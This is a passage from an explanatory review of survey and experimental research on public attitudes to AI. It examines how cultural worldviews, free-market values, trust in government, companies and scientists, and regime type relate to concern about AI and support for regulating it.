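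Among the students, who knew more than the public, those with more egalitarian values were less supportive of autonomous weapons, as cultural theory would predict. This hints that values may divide people more when they know more, as in the nanotechnology experiment, where values divided people only after they had learned about the technology. However, the comparison between the students and the public was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age, income, sex and nationality.

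The questionnaire's wording is another possible explanation for why individualism and egalitarianism both predicted support for using AI, when the two worldviews usually predict opposing views. Reverse-worded statements had worked badly in two pilot surveys, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues kept only statements where agreement counted toward individualism or egalitarianism. People who agree with almost any survey statement would score high on both values, and if they also agreed that people should use AI, both values would appear to predict support. The results changed little when O'Shaughnessy and colleagues dropped the least attentive respondents, which is some evidence against this explanation, although attentive people may also tend to agree with survey statements.

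The model may overcorrect when estimating the effect of risk aversion, because it holds skepticism about technology constant. If risk aversion lowers support for AI mainly by making people skeptical, its remaining association with support could be positive.

### Tests since ChatGPT

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) is the largest later test. It analyzes World Values Survey interviews, starting in 2024 or 2025, in which 40,960 people in 24 countries were asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 who chose one or the other, 57.4% said good. The survey doesn't include Kahan's scales, but it covers similar topics in more detail.

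Their results suggest that equality is too broad a category. In a group of mostly rich and secular countries that includes the United States, people who were more accepting of other races, religions and nationalities viewed AI more favorably, while support for redistribution had no clear link to views of AI. But among those whom Flanders and Nungsari call "secular cosmopolitan choice liberals", many of them in Canada and Sweden, people who wanted more redistribution viewed AI less favorably. Kahan's scale combines statements about discrimination with statements about the distribution of wealth. The 2021 finding may therefore hold for people who object to prejudice but not for those who object to inequality of wealth.

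Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into 11 profiles by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The share calling AI good ranged from 49.1% among religious social traditionalists to 62.2% among secular people with liberal views on private life and little confidence in institutions. Religious and secular profiles appeared near both the top and the bottom of the ranking. The profiles explained only 0.70% of the differences between individuals.

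Specific attitudes predicted views on AI better than whole profiles did. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, a machine-learning model using 287 survey items correctly identified which was which 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better, a belief closer to technology optimism than to individualism or hierarchy.

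*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) provides less support for cultural theory than it claims. It found that Americans who worried more about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other local road dangers as more serious. The paper presents this as evidence that worldviews organize risk perceptions, but it had no measure of worldviews, only demographics, ideology and party. Cultural theory also predicts that people will fear some dangers and dismiss others according to their values, so greater worry about both AI and drunk driving fits general anxiety at least as well.

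The recent rise in liberals' fear of extinction from AI fits the theory's original prediction better. So does the wide party gap that Annenberg found on AI's environmental effects, a type of risk the theory has long been used to explain. If egalitarians have also become more fearful of AI, they now resemble the egalitarians who feared nuclear power. But ideology is only a rough proxy for egalitarianism, and no one appears to have asked Americans the 2021 worldview questions again.

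### Objections to the scales

Critics say that the scales are too American. Kahan concedes that Douglas herself complained of their "American feel", especially the picture of hierarchy, which draws on the country's racial history. Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, compared 558 people in Arkansas with 1,374 in Seoul, using a rival set of 12 statements. They checked each scale with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer a scale's items consistently. For hierarchy, alpha was 0.68 in Arkansas but 0.36 in Seoul, so the three hierarchy statements hardly belonged together there. More individualistic people were less concerned about the environment in Arkansas and more concerned in Seoul. (The surveys were over three years apart, which may account for some of the difference.)

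Kahan replies that the underlying preferences may exist everywhere even if the survey statements that reveal them don't work in every country. A Swede has no reason to react as an American does to a complaint about "welfare cheats", so researchers should write new statements for each country. Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, did this for the United Kingdom. In a representative sample of 1,533 people, the new scales predicted perceived risks broadly in line with the theory.

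Comparisons between countries can't replace such scales. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the American finding on individualism to predict warmer attitudes to ChatGPT in individualistic cultures. But Kahan's theory is about disagreements within a society, and a pattern among individuals may not hold for national averages.

The evidence on hierarchy is weak even in the United States. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured it only as a lack of egalitarianism, but a person can reject a statement about equality without wanting stricter social ranks. They also examined each value separately, whereas Kahan expects particular combinations, such as hierarchy with individualism, to have their own effects. Neither they nor Kahan measured fatalism, the belief that nothing one does will make much difference. Many cultural theorists count it as a fourth worldview, but Kahan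 regards it as a personality trait rather than a way of life. The omission could matter for AI because a person may think the technology is dangerous and also that no one can stop it.

When researchers use Kahan's full individualism scale to predict support for regulating AI, the scale also partly measures that support, because one of its statements is that government regulations "are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money". It overlaps much less with worry about AI, so it is more regrettable that the 2021 survey had no question about worry.

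### Whether worldviews cause the differences

Like Cremaschi and colleagues, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values shape views of AI, rather than testing the direction of the link. They asked about values before mentioning AI so that thoughts of AI would not affect the answers, but they acknowledge that models with different causal directions could fit the same data.

Some cultural theorists, including Steve Rayner, doubt that worldviews are stable traits. In Rayner's account, worldviews belong to institutions, and people adopt and drop them as they move between settings. An engineer might then play down the dangers of AI at the office and fear them at a parents' meeting. Kahan proposed testing this by randomly moving people between institutions and seeing whether their risk perceptions changed, but knew of no one who had tried.

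The nanotechnology experiment randomly assigned the information people received, not their worldviews. It shows that people with different worldviews reacted differently to the same facts, but the reason could still be something that accompanies those worldviews. Lord tried to change the worldviews themselves. In an experiment with 594 people, some saw material meant to make them more egalitarian, combined with reminders of death, which some psychologists believe make people hold more firmly to their values. Neither their worldviews nor their perceptions of risk differed from the control group's, so the experiment couldn't show whether a change in worldview would alter what people fear.

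## Free-market values and opposition to regulating AI

People who favor free markets might see less danger in AI than others do, or they might oppose government action on AI however much danger they see. Survey questions about regulation alone can't distinguish these views. The difference matters because new evidence of danger might change the mind of someone who thinks AI is safe but have little effect on someone who thinks government makes most problems worse.

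### Worried but against regulation

Few people have thought much about how to govern AI, but many have firm views about government. A shop owner who believes that permits and inspections have hurt her business may oppose regulating AI without knowing much about it, because she dislikes state intervention in general. She may oppose it even if she thinks AI is dangerous, because she expects rules to arrive too late, expects large companies to shape them in ways that keep out small rivals, or thinks adults should be free to take risks.

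A simple model has support for regulation rise with perceived danger and fall with aversion to intervention:

support = perceived danger − aversion to intervention

If the shop owner scores 8 out of 10 on danger and 9 on aversion, her support for regulation is −1. A neighbor who scores 4 on danger and 2 on aversion has a support of 2, so the neighbor wants regulation despite being less worried than the shop owner.

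To test for aversion to regulation, researchers can compare people who see the same amount of danger in AI. If market-minded people still oppose regulation more, perceived danger can't fully explain their opposition. This test may understate aversion, though, if people who dislike a remedy also play down the problem, as Kahan argues individualists do.

### Whether market-minded people see less danger

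In Britain, political values predict people's views on at least some uses of AI. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) analyzed a survey of about 3,200 people in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, a chapter of the annual British Social Attitudes report. Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. Subtracting concern from benefit gave a net score from −3 to +3. The survey also placed people on a left-right scale and a separate libertarian-authoritarian scale.

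The table compares the most left-wing third with the most right-wing third. The last column gives the change in net score for each point further right, holding ethnicity, digital skills, income, age, education and the other scale fixed. These coefficients are in points on the net score, not β values.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
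| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.09 |
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.09 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.06 (not significant) |

Most of the difference between left and right was in how concerned they were. People on the left and right were about equally likely to call mental health chatbots beneficial (36% and 35%), but 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned about them. The left was also more likely to worry about job losses (62% vs. 44% for robotic care assistants) and discrimination (23% vs. 8% for welfare decisions).

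Faith in markets explains this pattern poorly. It should produce wide gaps between left and right on products that companies sell to consumers, such as driverless cars and language models, but the two sides barely differed on those. Two of the three widest gaps were over the state's use of AI to assess welfare claimants and to identify suspects. People on the right may worry less about those systems because of their views on welfare and crime.

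Evidence from other countries is weaker and mixed. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, used a November 2019 survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries. People further right had somewhat different worries about AI, but not clearly fewer. They were less likely to worry that AI would discriminate (B = −0.065), but slightly more likely to worry that there would be nobody to complain to (0.027) or that responsibility for accidents would be unclear (0.022). B is a logistic coefficient, the change in the logarithm of the odds for each step on a nine-step scale from left to right.

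Mansell, Beyer and colleagues report in *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence* that in 2023, more conservative Torontonians tended to be more optimistic about AI (β = 0.158) but not about technology in general (β = 0.016).

### Whether they oppose regulation at the same level of danger

The European survey comes closest to the test described above. It asked how to ensure that companies develop AI ethically. About 58% of respondents chose "public policy intervention is needed", 18% said the industry could deal with the issue itself, and the rest chose neither. Each step to the right politically lowered the odds of choosing public policy (B = −0.043) and raised the odds of choosing the industry (B = 0.038). With everything else at its average, these coefficients imply that support for public policy fell from about 63% at the far left to 54% at the far right, while support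 for self-regulation rose from about 15% to 20%.

Wilczek and colleagues then controlled for each worry separately. The coefficient for public policy stayed at −0.045 when they controlled for worry about responsibility or about complaints, and shrank to −0.032 when they controlled for worry about discrimination. So about a quarter of the link may reflect the right's lower concern about discrimination, and most of the rest looks like aversion to intervention. But three yes-or-no worries measure perceived danger only roughly, and no model included all three together.

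The Toronto study by Mansell and colleagues suggests something similar. It analyzed about 5,400 responses to a survey that followed the city's 2023 mayoral election. The survey asked whether people supported the use of AI and, separately, whether its use should be "encouraged or restricted". Left-right identity was about twice as strongly linked to the question about restriction (β = 0.079) as to the question about support (β = 0.039). Conservative voters were about average in their support for AI, but 0.15 standard deviations above average in wanting its use encouraged rather than restricted.

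These links are tiny, since a β of 0.079 would by itself explain only 0.6% of the differences. The respondents were unpaid volunteers in one city, and only 10% had voted Conservative in the 2021 federal election, compared with 34% of Canadian voters. The question also left out who would do the restricting.

In Britain, 76% of the left and 70% of the right said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Sippy and colleagues summarize this as equally high support, but the gap remains statistically significant after controls, with each point to the right lowering the odds of saying so by about 11%. The gap is still very small. By the formula used earlier for party gaps, it explains about 0.5% of the differences in answers, and income and digital skills predicted the answers better. The question is also an awkward measure of opposition to regulation, because people who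 are already comfortable with AI don't need laws to reassure them. The right's lower figure may therefore reflect less worry about AI.

American polling also fits the idea of aversion. In spring 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a much wider party gap on regulation than on AI's expected impact on the country, though party is only a rough stand-in for economic beliefs.

### A seven-country experiment

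*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, reports the largest experiment on these preferences. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education.

They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features:

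- its purpose was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation in AI
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it
- it would apply either nationally or internationally.

One pair might contain a government's national plan for safety and an industry's international plan for innovation. A single choice doesn't show which feature mattered. But the features are combined at random, so safety proposals come from governments as often as innovation proposals do. Any difference in how often people choose them must therefore be due to their purpose.

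People chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They preferred government to technology firms by only 2.9 points, and their preference for international over national rules was also much weaker than their preference for safety. These averages include the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. The result implies that people picked safety about 61% of the time when the purposes differed. The corresponding figure for government over firms is only about 52.5%.

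| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Government over firms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) |
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 |

The preference for safety was about equally strong for all three uses of AI. The preference for government was 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but close to zero (0.6 points) in the workplace, where private companies already make most of the decisions.

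Lundgren and Tallberg predicted, before collecting the data, that people on the left would favor government control more than people on the right. They found only a modest difference, and both groups made much the same choice between safety and innovation. Perceived risk mattered far more than political leaning, and people who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly.

Ideology also did not predict how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI "requires regulation". People on the left scored 0.09 points higher than those in the center, and people on the right scored 0.04 points lower, but neither difference was significant. People who saw high risk in AI scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw low risk.

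### Why left and right hardly differed

This null result matters here because the study's measure of ideology captures economic beliefs. It averages answers to three questions: whether incomes should be more equal, whether business ownership should be public or private, and whether governments or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. If market values strongly shaped views on regulating AI, this measure should have predicted those views.

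This result differs from those in Britain and Europe partly in statistical significance. The left still favored regulation slightly more than the right did, by 0.13 points, or 8% of a standard deviation. The other studies also found small links in this direction, and this one may have been too imprecise to detect an effect of that size.

However, none of the three questions is about regulating business, and people can support redistribution while opposing regulation. According to PsyPost's *Tech entrepreneurs don't fit the profile of libertarians*, American technology entrepreneurs were more liberal than Democratic donors on taxes and spending but more conservative on regulation. The index would count someone with those views as left-wing.

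Opponents of regulation also couldn't choose to have none, because both proposals in every pair in the experiment were regulations. Even control by technology firms was described as self-regulation. People could rate both proposals low, but few seem to have done so, since even the least popular combination averaged about 4.5 out of 7.

Pooling seven countries may also have hidden differences between them. Lundgren and Tallberg report the comparison of left and right for all the countries together, but private ownership is a different political issue in China than in the United States, and a link in one country could be diluted by its absence in another. Pooling also affects the study's correlation between ideology and perceived risk, in which market-minded people saw slightly more risk (r = 0.10), because it mixes differences between countries with differences between people.

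The analysis of whether AI requires regulation may also have understated the link between free-market values and opposition to regulation. It controlled for trust in government, and distrust of government may be one reason market-minded people oppose regulation. That control can't explain the weak result in the conjoint, which compared left and right directly.

More concrete questions might reveal more. Hemesath and Tepe (2024) ran a conjoint experiment on driverless cars with about 3,500 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, covering specific issues such as legal liability and data protection. Sippy and colleagues reviewed this and similar research on particular products, and describe the link between politics and preferences as statistically significant but small.

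### Libertarian citizens

There is little evidence on self-described libertarians among the public, as distinct from conservatives. This is unfortunate because aversion to state intervention should be easiest to see in libertarians.

The British "libertarians" are a different group, because that survey defines a libertarian as the opposite of an authoritarian and measures economic views on a separate left-right scale. A socialist who dislikes police powers could count as libertarian. These libertarians were keener on AI laws than authoritarians were (77% compared with 67%) and less positive about facial recognition in policing (a net score of 0.7 compared with 1.6).

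The British data could still help because the same people answered both sets of questions. Sippy and colleagues give no results for people who are both right-wing and libertarian, but their coefficients allow a rough estimate. Moving one point to the right lowers the log odds of wanting AI laws by 0.12, and moving one point toward the libertarian end raises them by 0.21. Someone one point further right and one point more libertarian would therefore be slightly more likely to want such laws. This assumes that the two effects add together, which may be wrong for committed free-market libertarians.

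In Canada, the closest group to libertarians is voters for the People's Party, which combines conservative, populist and some libertarian policies. Their support for AI was 0.48 standard deviations below average, the lowest among voters for the five main parties. But only 76 of them took part in the Toronto survey, and their populism may explain the result better than any libertarian beliefs.

### Naming a cost, a regulator or a foreign rival

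It is easy to agree that "AI requires regulation" because the statement mentions no downside. Market values might matter more when a question includes one. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% of American voters surveyed in March 2025 wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair "even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness. Canadians gave similar answers when the Angus Reid Institute (2026) asked about heavy regulation that would slow development. According to HRD's *Can governments ‘heavily regulate' AI and tech companies?*, 68% favored it and 16% would leave regulation to the private sector.

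Hearing the case against regulation doesn't seem to reverse these majorities either. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people a short briefing on each policy before they judge it (method described in its *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). In its 2025 survey, people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities of both parties backed all five proposals for domestic regulation (CISSM, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

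Most people in these polls accept the tradeoff, but the published results don't show whether people with free-market views are less willing to. The seven-country experiment is more useful here because choosing safety often meant giving up a proposal for innovation. Participants' economic beliefs made little difference to that choice.

Naming a regulator doesn't clearly widen the gap between left and right. In Britain, fewer people said that approval by "a government regulator" would make them comfortable than said the same of laws, but the drop was similar on both sides, which were 3 points apart on the regulator and 6 points apart on laws. Conservative areas of the United States are not reliably hostile to government action on AI. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, describes a survey of almost 6,200 people, focused on five Republican-leaning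 states and Michigan, in which most supported robust regulation and penalties for companies whose AI causes harm. Some free-market supporters may accept such penalties more readily than a licensing agency, because making companies pay for damage leaves them free to decide what to build.

Competition with other countries divides Americans more. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* describes a May 2026 poll in which about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. The question was about cooperation in general, not China, and the split may have more to do with national sovereignty than with markets. In the seven-country experiment, people who favored international cooperation even if it meant giving up some sovereignty preferred international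 AI rules, but economic left-right beliefs made little difference to that preference.

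## Trust in government, technology companies and scientists

Most people can't check how an AI model works or how well a company tested it, so they may rely on their opinion of the companies that build AI, the officials who regulate it and the scientists who comment on it.

Institutional trust is confidence that an institution will act competently and in the public interest. Surveys often measure only part of this. *Post-Pandemic Surges in Public Trust in the United Kingdom* draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which people were asked how far they trusted the government, university researchers and big technology companies "to act in your best interest". This wording leaves out competence, and a person could think the government means well but doubt that it understands AI.

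### What each kind of trust should predict

People who trust AI companies to test their products and hold back dangerous ones will presumably worry less about AI and see less need to regulate it.

Trust in government could lower concern about AI, because people who trust officials expect them to catch problems. *From institutional trust to AI adoption*, a study of AI in Chinese public services, predicts this on the grounds that confidence in government signals oversight, safeguards and ways to correct mistakes. Trust in government could also raise support for regulation, because people expect the rules to work.

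Trust in government can make the same person less worried about AI and more supportive of regulating it. Suppose support for regulation equals perceived danger multiplied by the perceived chance that rules will work. A distrustful citizen who rates the danger at 8 out of 10 and the chance at 0.3 has a support score of 2.4. If she came to trust the government, she might lower her danger rating to 6 and raise the chance to 0.7, which would increase her support to 4.2.

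Trust in scientists should make people believe what scientists tell them, so it should raise concern about AI among people who hear scientists' warnings and lower concern among people who hear their reassurances.

### Trust in government and concern about AI

The broadest evidence comes from Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, a Pew report on 25 countries surveyed in the first half of 2025. In the median country, 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to have this trust than people who were more concerned than excited. The difference ranged from 12 points in Indonesia to 35 in Greece, where 51% of the excited and 16% of the concerned trusted their country. (Pew couldn't make this comparison in the United States because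 it asked the two questions of different samples.)

The gap in Greece is large, but only 10% of Greeks were mainly excited. When group sizes are taken into account, answers about concern and excitement explain about 6% of the differences in trust in Greece and about 3% in the United Kingdom. About 33% of Britons who trusted their country to regulate AI were mainly concerned, compared with 49% of other Britons.

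Part of this link may have little to do with regulators protecting people. In 15 countries, people who were excited about AI were also more likely to trust China to regulate it. In Mexico, 56% of the excited and 32% of the concerned did so. Chinese regulators can restrain Chinese companies, but they do little else to protect Mexicans from AI, so general optimism probably affects both excitement and trust. People's answers also seem to depend on their overall opinion of a country. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view.

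Trust in general seems to matter less than trust in a particular institution. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist asked people how much they wanted AI involved in tasks such as forecasting the weather and delivering a court judgment. General trust and social trust had only small, indirect effects on the answers. Trust in AI had a large effect, which is unsurprising because trusting AI and wanting it involved are nearly the same attitude.

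### Who holds the White House

In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Pew Research Center asked 3,605 Americans whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Republicans were more likely to trust it (54%) than Democrats (36%). The order reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans trusted to regulate AI effectively. Democrats' lower trust in the United States evidently did not come from a general doubt that a government could regulate AI.

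Pew has a better test of whether these answers follow the presidency, because it asked a slightly different question under both Joe Biden and Trump. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the shares with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly:

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | February 2026 |
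|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| US government | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| US companies | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Republicans went from being 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government to being 13 points less likely. The share of all adults who doubted it rose only from 62% to 67%, so most of the change is not visible in the national figure. In most of the countries that Poushter and colleagues polled, supporters of the governing party were likewise more trusting than other people.

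But the presidency doesn't explain everything. Most Democrats lacked confidence in the government even under Biden, and most Republicans lacked it under Trump. Confidence in companies also swung by 13 points between the parties, although elections don't decide who runs them. Some Americans may now associate the companies with the administration. The data cover only one change of president, so it's hard to separate the effect of Trump's return from that of other events in those two years.

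The swing in confidence might help explain why Republicans stopped being the more concerned party. Between 2023 and 2025, Republican concern fell by about 14 points relative to Democratic concern. Among Britons, those who trust are 16 points less likely to be mainly concerned than those who don't. If trust had the same effect on Americans, a 29-point swing in confidence would move the party gap in concern by about 5 points (0.29 × 16), or about a third of the actual change. Even this estimate assumes that trust causes the whole British difference. The American surveys of confidence and concern also cover somewhat different years.

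### Trust and support for regulation

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) tests the predictions about regulation with data from AIMS, an American survey. People who trusted the government to regulate AI supported regulation more, while those who trusted companies to develop AI safely supported it less. Trust and perceived risk were moderately to strongly linked to support for slowing AI development and banning certain AI technologies.

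Comparing the parties gives the opposite result for government. In 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, yet they were much more likely to want more regulation. The two findings could both be true if Democrats favor regulation for other reasons and the more trusting Democrats favor it most. Trust can also refer either to institutions or to the people running them. A Democrat who trusts federal agencies but not their current leaders could reasonably want stronger AI laws and expect this administration to enforce them badly.

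The results for companies also vary. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the seven-country study, people with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale of agreement that AI "requires regulation" than people with low trust. The difference for trust in government was 0.12 points, and neither was clearly distinguishable from zero. Someone who trusts AI companies might accept some rules but oppose the bans and slowdowns that the AIMS survey asked about. The seven-country model also held perceived risk constant, so its estimates exclude any effect trust has by making AI seem safer.

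Many Americans would let the technology industry oversee itself even though most lack confidence in it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters thought the industry should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Voters had to choose among institutions, and those who chose the industry may have done so mainly because they trusted politicians even less.

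### Trust in scientists

Americans trust experts on AI more than they trust technology companies or the government. Fathom, a group that works on AI governance, found in its *Insights Report 2025* that 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50% for technology companies and 35% for the federal government. Support for experts was similar in both parties. These figures don't show whether people who trust experts are more or less worried about AI.

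A survey can miss the influence of trust in scientists when people hear different messages from them. Suppose half the public mostly hears scientists warn about AI and the other half mostly hears them praise it. If β for trust in scientists is 0.20 in the first half and −0.20 in the second, a survey of everyone would find a β near zero, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that scientists have no influence. A useful survey would also ask what people think scientists believe about AI. An experiment could go further by randomly assigning the message and checking whether it has a larger effect on people who trust scientists.

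### What a Bayesian network adds

Cremaschi and colleagues analyzed a June 2023 German survey of 1,506 people, which had no direct question about trust in institutions. In the closest question, respondents judged whether the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough, so their answers partly reflect their opinion of the regulator.

A Bayesian network maps all the variables together, so one variable can be the outcome of some and a predictor of others, whereas a regression has a single outcome. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to predict the second directly. If there is no arrow between two variables, any link between them runs through others on the map. Cremaschi and colleagues searched for the map that best balanced fit against complexity, then repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and kept the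 arrows that appeared often enough.

One route on their map runs from the fear that AI will become uncontrollable, through opinion of the EU rules, to support for legal requirements on AI. Of people who strongly agreed that AI will become uncontrollable, 48% found the rules not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Support for legal requirements was 93% among people who found the rules not strict enough, 92% among those who found them appropriate and 73% among those who found them too strict. Multiplying the probabilities along this route gives about 91% support among the most fearful and 88% among the least, a small difference that a regression controlling for opinion of the rules would miss. Fear affects opinion of the rules much more than support for legal requirements, because 90% of Germans in the survey already supported them.

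The study's headline figures overstate the links to support for legal requirements. Cremaschi and colleagues report that opinion of the EU rules accounts for 32.9% of the variance in that support, voting intention for 13.4% and exposure to AI in the media for 12.3%. Recalculating from their probability tables gives about 4.5%, 2% and 2% of the total variance between people. The published figures are about seven times larger, apparently because they are shares of only the variance that the network can predict.

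The links in the network also differed with how people saw AI. Among people who saw it as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, voting intention was directly linked to support for legal requirements. Among those who saw it as an opportunity, or as both, support depended only on their opinion of the EU rules.

Although 77% of respondents had not heard of the EU rules, only 8% answered "don't know" when asked to judge them. Many of these judgments must rest on something other than knowledge of the rules, such as general confidence in regulators or general unease about AI. Among people who found the rules too weak, 60% strongly feared uncontrollable AI, compared with 29% of those who found them appropriate. This would be expected if confidence in a regulator calms people, but fear could equally make any set of rules seem too weak. The network map draws the arrow from fear to judgments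 of the rules. This is weak evidence for that direction, because reversing an arrow often leaves a network that fits the data just as well.

### Democracies and autocracies

People in more democratic countries tend to accept AI less, according to *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025). If acceptance depends on trust in those in charge of AI, we might expect the opposite, since citizens of democracies can vote out a bad government. The paper combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. The coefficients below show how many points a country's average attitude changes, on scales from 1 to 7, for each additional point on the democracy index.

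| Outcome | Democracy alone | With all controls | R², democracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.046 | 0.485 |
| Perceived trustworthiness of AI | −0.173 | −0.068 | 0.595 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.044 (not significant) | 0.472 |

Democracy alone explains about half of the differences between countries, but it can't be compared directly with the individual-level predictors in earlier sections. Averaging thousands of answers removes the differences between people in the same country, which leaves much less to explain. Most of the link with democracy disappears once Kiss and Rosa-García account for income, age, sex, education and knowledge of AI. They warn about overfitting, since the full model has 11 predictors for only 47 countries.

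The researchers suggest that people who live with unexplained official decisions get used to them and so demand fewer explanations from AI. People may also defer to authority or defend the system they live under. The link remained when the researchers excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. The link could also have other explanations. The survey used online panels, which may represent different kinds of people in rich and poor countries, and some people under authoritarian governments may hesitate to criticize a technology their leaders promote.

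Trust in government could explain why attitudes to AI differ between types of regime. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European countries, in which citizens of flawed democracies trusted government bodies more than citizens of full democracies did, and were also more positive about AI. Across the 25 countries in Poushter and colleagues, concern about AI also tended to be lower where more people trusted their own country to regulate it (a correlation of about −0.51). Trust was highest in India, where 89% trusted their country to regulate AI and 19% were mainly concerned about it, and lowest in Greece, where the figures were 22% and 47%. Australia was an exception, with 65% trusting their country to regulate AI and 49% mainly concerned.

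### Whether fear of AI lowers trust

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) tested whether concern about AI affects trust, the reverse of the direction assumed so far. The research began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. The survey took place in April and May 2021, according to *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (Tognetti, 2026). The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, slightly toward the view that AI destroys more jobs than it creates (ScienceBlog, *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*). People who leaned toward that view were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after controlling for political, demographic and technology-related factors.

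They then ran two experiments, with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Each participant saw one of two scenarios, in which AI either replaced human labor or created new jobs. In both countries, people who saw the replacement scenario reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. An earlier version of the paper reported the same pattern among 400 Americans.

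Random assignment means that the scenarios caused these differences, but comparing two opposite futures can't show whether the bad one lowered trust or the good one raised it. Participants may also have been reporting how they thought people would feel in the future they had just read about, rather than a loss of trust today. Raff acknowledges in the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* that the study did not test why the scenarios had an effect. The experiments measured trust in democracy and its institutions, so they can't show whether people also lost confidence in AI companies or scientists. They also dealt only with jobs, and a warning about human extinction might affect trust differently.

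Even so, the result weakens any claim based on a single survey that trust explains concern. If one standard deviation more trust lowered concern by 0.10 standard deviations, and one standard deviation more concern lowered trust by the same amount, the two would correlate at about −0.20. A researcher who assumed that trust affects concern but not the reverse would then estimate the effect of trust at about twice its true size.

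People who lose trust in politics may still support regulation. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that 37.5% of respondents expected AI to replace workers' skills, reduce employment and wages, and benefit only firms. These people favored taxing and regulating AI. Fear of losing work may therefore make people want the government to act but also doubt that it will.

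## Populist and conspiratorial attitudes

Some people distrust almost anyone with power, not just a particular institution that has let them down. Researchers measure this broad suspicion mainly through populist attitudes (the belief that politics is a struggle between ordinary people and a corrupt elite) and conspiracy mentality (a general readiness to explain events by secret plots of powerful groups). AI is an easy target for people with either attitude. RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) pointed out that large technology companies have developed most AI, and that the military, tax authorities and police use it.

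### Shared distrust

In *Generalized Dispositional Distrust as the Common Core of Populism and Conspiracy Mentality*, Thielmann and Hilbig (2023) used scales that ask people how they view power. A typical populism item is that politics "usually boils down to a struggle between the people and the powerful", and a typical conspiracy item is that "a few powerful groups of people determine the destiny of millions".

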